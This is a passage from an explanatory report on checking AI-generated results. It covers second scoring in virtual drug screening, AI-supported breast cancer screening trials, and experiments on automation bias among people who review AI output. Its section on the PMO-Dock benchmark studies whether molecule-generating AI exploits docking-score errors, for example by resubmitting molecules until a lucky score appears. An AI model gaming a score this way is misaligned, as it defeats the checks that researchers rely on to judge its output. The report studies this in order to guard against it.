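Clumping could have produced some of these results, so the researchers also tested the ten strongest inhibitors for it, and only one formed particles. None of the 39 flagged molecules tested was active, so the true share of active molecules among those flagged is probably below about 7%, low enough to justify discarding them. But the second score still misses many errors. Of the molecules that passed both scores, 43% were inactive, so chemists still had to make and test them all.

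The method sometimes rejects good molecules. Across nine targets, it flagged 7% to 19% of the top docking hits, and for three of those targets the flagged hits included one potent molecule each. Results also depend on which second score is used. On the 128 molecules, one slower method caught at most 24 artefacts and wrongly flagged nine real inhibitors, while another caught 37 and wrongly flagged none. Both needed more computing than the method in the table, so more computing doesn't guarantee a better second check.

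AI models that predict how a protein and a molecule fit together could also serve as a second score. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on the same viral protein as CACHE #3. For 489 molecules with known crystal structures, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and an ordinary docking program placed 40%.

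Placing a molecule that is known to bind is a different task from deciding whether a molecule binds at all. Kim and colleagues also used the models to look for false hits among hundreds of docked molecules that laboratories had tested against three other proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence score for its placements separated real hits from false ones less well than the docking score did. Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a molecule binds, did better than AlphaFold 3. Each type of score agreed only modestly with the laboratory results, but their errors were partly independent, so combining them may help. In earlier work, researchers had altered proteins to block the binding site, and such models still gave their placements high confidence scores. A high confidence score alone is therefore poor evidence of binding.

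Generative AI systems design new molecules instead of choosing from a library, and developers often train or steer them with docking scores. *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, tests whether they exploit errors in the score. It reports that visual inspection of the designs found no odd or implausible structures. This rules out the crudest kind of exploitation, in which a system builds nonsense that scores well, but not the kind that fills the top of large docking lists, where molecules can look normal and still fail to bind. Detecting those molecules requires a different scoring method or a laboratory test.

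*PMO-Dock* also found that docking the same molecule twice can give different scores. Three separate runs at a standard setting gave more stable results than a single run at a more thorough setting. A generator that could resubmit a molecule until it got a lucky score could easily pass, so averaging several runs is a sensible precaution, although it removes only random error.

### What confirmation leaves unchecked

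A confirmed hit has been shown to bind to its target in a laboratory assay, but this doesn't show that it changes what the target does. Wang and colleagues measured both binding and effect on function for the viral protein in the previous CACHE competition, and found that the two were unrelated. A compound could bind well and still leave the protein working normally. Four of the five analogues that bound to the protein also bound, more weakly, to an unrelated human protein. The fifth was specific to the viral protein but inhibited it only weakly.

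A compound that works on a purified protein may be unable to enter a cell, or may harm cells in some other way. One of the four compounds left at the end of the IQGAP1 search killed cancer cells whether or not they had normal amounts of IQGAP1, so the researchers dropped it. The other three slowed the cells' growth and movement, but rat liver extract broke down half of each compound in less than 12 minutes. Chemists would have to redesign them before they could last long in an animal. The team had started with 78,500 molecules and run six kinds of test to find these three starting points for a drug.

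While CACHE #3 was under way, a separate group developed a molecule called AVI-4206 for the competition's target protein. It improved survival in infected animals and worked against the virus in lab-grown human airway tissue. These results are much stronger evidence than a binding assay can give, but clinical trials would still need to establish a safe dose and whether the molecule benefits patients.

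Confirming that a drug reaches its target seems to help later in development. St John-Campbell and Bhalay report that AstraZeneca found its drugs more likely to get through mid-stage trials when it had good evidence that the target mattered in the disease and a way to measure whether the drug was reaching it. No screen tests whether the target matters in the disease, so even perfect hit-confirmation tests would let through molecules aimed at the wrong protein.

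This also affects how to judge drugs that AI systems helped to design. The first trials in people mainly test safety, and later ones test whether the drug works. Success in the first trials would suggest that the AI-designed molecules are well made, but it wouldn't show that their targets were better chosen. A fair comparison would also have to match them with conventional drugs for similar targets, since a drug aimed at a well-understood protein has better odds than one aimed at a new protein.

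### More hypotheses than tests

AI systems can propose molecules and other hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them, so someone has to choose what to test next. A poor choice can delay the testing of good ideas for years. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

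More testing capacity and better selection would both increase the number of confirmed hits. Automated laboratories, like those already used in materials science, could add capacity. At the 1.6% hit rate of CACHE #3, a laboratory that can test 100 molecules a month will confirm one or two hits a month, however many candidates its computers propose. If better selection raised the rate to 5%, it would confirm five.

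## Trials of AI in breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes X-ray large numbers of women who feel well, to find the few who have cancer. In recent Swedish and German studies, fewer than one woman in a hundred had it. With so few cancers, even very accurate readers recall more healthy women than women with cancer. A false alarm brings a woman back for more imaging, makes her anxious and sometimes leads to a biopsy. A missed cancer may keep growing until the woman notices symptoms. Cancers found between screenings, called *interval cancers*, generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

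The true-pass rate matters much more in breast cancer screening than in drug screening, because a woman can die if her cancer is missed, while a chemist who wrongly rejects a good molecule can usually find another. Doctors call the true-pass rate *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom the screening recalls. *Specificity*, the share of healthy women whom it clears, is 100% minus the false-pass rate.

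### From AI score to biopsy

European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. They can take doubtful cases to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman. Recalled women have further imaging, such as ultrasound or MRI, and some then have a biopsy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, give counts for each step in PRAIM, a German study:

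| Step | Women | Share found to have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 461,818 | 0.6% |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 54,337 | 5% |
| Recalled | 19,330 | 15% |
| Recommended for biopsy | 4,824 | 60% |

As in drug screening, the later checks cost more per case and deal with far fewer cases.

The AI is used at the start of this sequence. In the Swedish trial MASAI, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of images expected at each score. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were instructed to read each image without the marks before looking at them, and to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

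The AI therefore flagged images as suspicious and marked where, but it decided only how many radiologists would read each one. Radiologists decided whom to recall, and pathologists confirmed the cancers from tissue samples.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years.

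| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's researchers assume that a radiologist does 50 readings an hour. At that rate, AI support saved nearly 1,000 hours of radiologists' time, though the software also costs money.

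The main question was whether screening with fewer readings would miss more cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the trial met its criterion, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 vs. 48) and fewer of the types with a poorer prognosis (43 vs. 59). These differences are encouraging but based on small numbers.

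The trial tested the whole procedure, so its results don't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks. It also used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, in a programme that recalls few women. Less experienced radiologists might do worse when they read alone. The software dates from 2021 or earlier, so newer systems may perform differently.

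### The PRAIM study

PRAIM covered 12 German sites, 119 radiologists and five makes of X-ray machine, but it was observational, and radiologists chose for each image whether to use the AI viewer. The AI tagged 57% of images as "normal" and gave an alert, called the safety net, for the most suspicious 1.5%. The alert appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the image not suspicious, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

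Some radiologists read the images tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the suspicious images in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit during the study and changed their analysis to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read each image. The adjustment reverses the comparison of recalls:

| | Recalls per 1,000 women | Cancers per 1,000 women | Share of recalls that were cancer |
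|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, unadjusted | 44.5 | 6.4 | 14.5% |
| Without AI, unadjusted | 38.4 | 6.0 | 15.6% |
| With AI, adjusted | 37.4 | 6.7 | 17.9% |
| Without AI, adjusted | 38.3 | 5.7 | 14.9% |

After adjustment, screening with AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a placebo, which should have no effect, in place of the AI. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but the interval of −9.9% to 11.6% does not rule out a moderate bias. PRAIM alone would be weak evidence that AI finds more cancers. It is more persuasive alongside MASAI, which found a similar benefit and avoided this risk of bias by assigning women at random.

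In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0.

### The cost of a recall and of a missed cancer

Hernström and colleagues note that treatment costs rise with the stage of a cancer, but neither study estimated the cost of a recall or a missed cancer. The number of false alarms per cancer found still gives a threshold for judging whether recalls are worthwhile. If a group of recalls produces ten false alarms per cancer, they are worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

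| Group of recalls | False alarms per cancer found |
|---|---|
| PRAIM, after an accepted AI alert | 1.7 |
| MASAI, AI-supported | 2.3 |
| MASAI, standard | 2.9 |
| PRAIM, images the AI had tagged normal | 94 |

In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images the AI had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. Most people would probably accept two or three false alarms to find one cancer, but 94 is harder to judge. Only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy, so for most of them the recall meant further imaging and a period of worry. If a missed cancer shortens a life, it could well be more than 94 times as bad as such a recall.

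In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms. The true increase in false alarms could be as high as 11%, or about 85, but that would still be about one per extra cancer. Extra false alarms are therefore a weak objection to this use of AI. A stronger objection is that some of the extra cancers may not have needed treatment.

### Checking what the AI flags and what it clears

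When an AI flags an image, people check it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, breaks down the AI group's results by score for the first 80,000 women in the MASAI trial. The AI put 490 images in the top 1%. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer, and further imaging and biopsies ruled it out in the other 53. If the radiologists had recalled all 490 women, at least 28% of them would have had cancer. By using their own judgement about whom to recall, they raised this to 72%.

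A low score is also a proposal, namely that the image is normal, but it leads to fewer checks:

| AI score | Images | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The 30,464 low-scoring images contained only six of the cancers that screening found. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 186, so the scores are very informative.

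Those six are only the cancers found by a single radiologist who knew that the score was low. The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The reading was therefore not independent of the AI, and wrong AI advice can sway radiologists. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. Images tagged normal may be easier to read, but the tag may also make radiologists less careful.

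Wrong clearances also take much longer to count than false alarms. Every recalled woman has further tests, so doctors usually recognise a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. MASAI's researchers published false-alarm results in 2023 and interval-cancer results only in 2026. A radiologist who dismisses an AI alert also clears the woman. PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

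Programmes differ in how much they rely on the AI's clearances. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which the AI could only add checks. Two people read every image as usual, and if they cleared one that the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers looked at it again. In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, the AI could clear an image by itself.

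| Study | Images the AI finds suspicious | Images the AI finds low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | Extra senior readers if the usual readers clear them | Two readers |
| PRAIM | Two readers, with an alert if one using the AI viewer clears them | Two readers, with a "normal" tag in the AI viewer |
| MASAI | Two readers | One reader |
| Córdoba | Two readers with AI support | No reader |

The Córdoba trial applied both standard double reading and the AI strategy to the same 31,301 women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy cut the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls also rose by about 15%. The share of recalls that were cancer therefore stayed about the same. Radiologists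 still read the low-risk images under the standard strategy, so the trial could count the cancers they found in images the AI had cleared. Cancers that both missed would appear only in follow-up.

The other studies give a rough idea of how much this last reading adds to cancer detection. In MASAI, radiologists had to read about 5,000 low-scoring images to find one cancer, which takes about 100 hours at 50 readings an hour. Images with a score of 10 were read twice, which took about half an hour per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the images tagged normal in PRAIM, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those images, about 1% of those found in the AI group.

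A programme that stops reading low-risk images loses a way of noticing when the AI starts to fail. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, where it detected 25% of the interval cancers. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold. If a similar shift made an AI clear too many images unread, the programme might not notice until interval cancers rose. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images would help, but at 0.2 detectable cancers per 1,000 images, they would find only about two in 10,000. Tracking changes in the AI's scores would give an earlier warning.

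Another option is to give some cleared women a different kind of test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, in which an AI picked out 1,315 women at high risk from those with negative mammograms. The trial randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. It counted interval cancers, invasive cancers over 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes as failures of early detection. Over 27 months, the failure rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about three women compared with 17. MRI can show tumours that X-rays miss, but it is too expensive to offer to everyone. The AI helped by choosing a group in which cancer was common enough to make the scan worthwhile.

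### Whether the extra cancers needed treatment

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to surgery or other treatment that only harms the woman. A biopsy can't rule out overdiagnosis, because it shows whether a growth is cancer and how aggressive it looks, but not how it would have developed untreated. Doctors treat most of the cancers they find, so they rarely learn which were harmless. Researchers have to compare groups of women instead.

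MASAI's figures leave the question open. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had about 65 more diagnoses in total. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap in diagnoses (a rough 95% interval is 10 to 120). The rest must be cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, or that would otherwise never have been diagnosed.

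The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about whether the extra cancers were harmless. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and each group had three. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, a type that often becomes invasive. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the standard group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive-looking grade.

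*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the MASAI results to suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But harmless cancers can also fit this description, so the evidence is weaker than the panel implies. PRAIM gives more reason for concern because, after adjustment, in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance.

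Overdiagnosis would also inflate the sensitivity figures, because every harmless cancer found counts as a correct detection. If all 65 extra cancers diagnosed in MASAI were harmless, sensitivity for the remaining cancers would be about 77% instead of 80.5%, still slightly above the 73.8% for standard reading.

The next screening round should help to settle the matter. If AI only found cancers earlier, the women in MASAI's AI group should have about 65 fewer cancers in later rounds than those in the standard group. If the two groups' totals don't even out, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless. A larger trial could measure this more precisely. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England's EDITH trial has begun recruiting. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, more than six times as many as took part in MASAI.

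## Experiments on people checking AI output

The breast screening trials measured how well radiologists and AI did together, but not how often radiologists accept a wrong suggestion. Many AI systems depend on that false-pass rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their output. Researchers measure the false-pass rate by showing people AI output with known errors. The results range from 0% to perhaps 80%, depending on how experienced the checkers are, how visible the errors are and how common the errors are. The formulas therefore can't use a single figure for human review.

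### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
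|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The inexperienced radiologists' false-pass rate could be as high as 80%, about the same as their true-pass rate. If it were that high, their agreement with a suggestion would be no evidence that the suggestion was right. The actual rate is probably somewhat lower, because some of them may have chosen a third rating that was also wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the false-pass rate is at most about 55%.

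These figures don't apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the later images. Radiologists who used such an unreliable system every day would probably learn to distrust it.

Experience protected readers more against AI errors in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

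Training in using AI didn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the group with error-free advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group given errors was right about 62% of the time on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many of those errors the physicians would have made anyway.

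### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

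| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, human review will help less as AI systems overtake the people who check them. But the averages mostly cover decisions between fixed options. On tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

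Later studies of doctors and language models mostly fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), meta-analyses from that year found that language models improve clinicians' diagnoses on average, but the effect varies widely and many of the studies are at risk of bias.

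Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to separate the good effects from the bad. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

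| AI's answer | Decisions | Physicians wrong before seeing it | Physicians wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) | 61 (66%) |

The AI helped overall because it was usually right. But when it was wrong, it misled physicians in 17 of the 48 cases where they had started with the right answer, and they corrected none of their 44 initial wrong answers. The physicians were also initially wrong more often on questions the AI got wrong, so their errors were not fully independent of the AI's. Copying the AI's answers would have produced 92 errors, compared with the physicians' 128.

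Pooling separate diagnoses from people and AI may work better than having people check the AI's output. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, which found that pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those from either people or AI models alone, because the two tend to make different errors. Pooling avoids automation bias because nobody has to judge the AI's answer, but it requires a full human diagnosis for every case.

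### When people bother to check

People may follow an AI to save effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route.

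In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the screen highlighted the route, because they only had to look for a place where it crossed a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") didn't help at any size, presumably because following it took too much work. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people tried this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a right answer was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents.

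Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. This is the same comparison as in the formulas, except that the effort and gains are the checker's own rather than the organisation's.

Checking was unusually easy in the mazes because every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly broke the rules. But a language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, which may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing people explanations or the AI's confidence. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained errors.

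Programmers can run code to test it, but they have to choose a test that would expose the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent on short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made automatic checks fail, or had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed a problem when the checks failed. When the checks didn't catch a defect, participants often missed it too while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal it or misread the evidence when they found it.

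Visible errors may also make people more careful later. One person interviewed for the same study said that finding an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it". *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that law students in India who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. The ratings are self-reported, and students who check more will also find more fabrications, so finding them may not be what led students to check more.

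### The prevalence effect

If people check because they have recently seen errors, they will check a more reliable AI less carefully. Research on visual search gives a reason to expect this. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people looked for targets in a series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found this *prevalence effect* in trained radiologists and airport security officers too.

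Suppose the same thing happens when people check AI output, and the share of outputs that are wrong falls from 10% to 1%. For every 10,000 outputs:

| Wrong outputs | Share missed | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 7% | 930 | 70 (0.7%) |
| 100 (1%), equally careful checker | 7% | 93 | 7 (0.07%) |
| 100 (1%), less careful checker | 30% | 70 | 30 (0.3%) |

The better AI makes a tenth as many errors, but the number people accept falls only from 70 to 30. It is still safer, and would be unless people missed more than 70% of its errors. But each error caught now takes about 13 times as much checking, since people find 70 errors instead of 930 in the same number of outputs. The illustration may overstate how much less careful people become, because the 7% comes from a test in which half the images had a target, and people probably miss more when only 10% do.

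Rarity seems to affect how people search for targets and what they count as one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that when targets are rare, people usually want stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. They also raise fewer false alarms, so a checker who misses more AI errors may reject fewer good outputs. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

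How often each kind of error occurs also affects whether people catch it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person who reliably catches an AI's common mistakes may therefore still miss a rare one.

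Adding more checkers doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Majority voting increases errors when each voter is usually wrong, as in Aksu's model of committees. If three independent voters each miss 51.1% of the cancerous cells, their majority vote misses about 51.7%. Letting any one person flag a cell would catch more cancerous cells but also cause more false alarms.

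All this evidence concerns images. It is less certain how strongly the effect applies to people who read AI-written text or code, although the silent defects in the programming study suggest that these readers have a similar problem.

### How much time programmers lose or gain

Checking also takes time, which can cancel what the AI saves. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

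Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. By a rough calculation, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, including 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, but spent less time writing code themselves.

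These developers knew their projects very well and had to meet high standards, so checking mattered a lot and the AI could add little. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or to later AI systems.

A second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, suggested that AI sped developers up rather than slowing them down (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten of the original developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them unaided. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up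 of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially.

The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date, but nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median reports were that AI made people three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason METR gives for doubting the size of these figures is that its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed, gave the lowest estimates of value.

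Speed also depends on how much review an AI system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing sources gives people something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, some physicians started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Apparent support also made physicians more willing to accept right answers from the AI, which they did in 93 of 121 cases with it and 17 of 50 without it. Every physician saw the sources,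 so the study can't show whether they would have accepted more errors if the sources had been hidden.

Lawyers could use software to check the sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84% of the errors, but judging from its scores, only about 41% of its flags were correct. A lawyer who followed up every flag would spend most of that time on false alarms and still miss 16% of the errors.

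Making people think before they see the AI's answer or explanation has had mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures, including a compulsory wait, led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. As with any stricter check, this could be worthwhile where accepted errors do serious harm. But committing to an answer first is not a strong defence. All of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and when the AI was wrong they still gave up about a third of their right answers. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both orders gave better results than conventional resources, but working with the AI was not clearly better than using the AI alone.

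Some measures add work without helping people find more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the prevalence effect. People didn't find more rare targets when they were forced to respond more slowly or when two people searched together. The only change that helped was adding short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

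Seeding known errors into the work uses the same idea. Epping and colleagues tested it on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cell images were cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on them. When half of these were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. The platform already used such test images, so changing the mix required no extra checking. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A statistical correction for their tendency to underestimate rare cases reduced errors further.

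*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding breast screening with test images didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Two readers cost more, however, so seeding could still be attractive if its sensitivity were nearly as high.

Random audits, in which an expert rechecks a sample of accepted outputs, mainly measure errors. None of these experiments tested whether the prospect of an audit makes people more careful. When errors are rare, audits are also a slow way to estimate how often people miss them. In the example where 1% of outputs are wrong and people miss 30% of those errors, an audit of 1,000 accepted outputs would find about three errors. Planting 100 known errors would reveal about 30 misses, enough to estimate the false-pass rate to within about nine percentage points. But the planted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, and because they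 make errors more common, people may check more carefully during the test than they normally do.

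## Case reports from mathematics, computing and materials science

A proof checker applies the same rules to the millionth line of a proof as to the first, so it doesn't miss rare errors through inattention, as people can. It is the strongest check regularly used on AI output. Exact arithmetic is about as reliable where it applies. Scoring programs and automated laboratory analysis are weaker because they test only what their designers thought to test.

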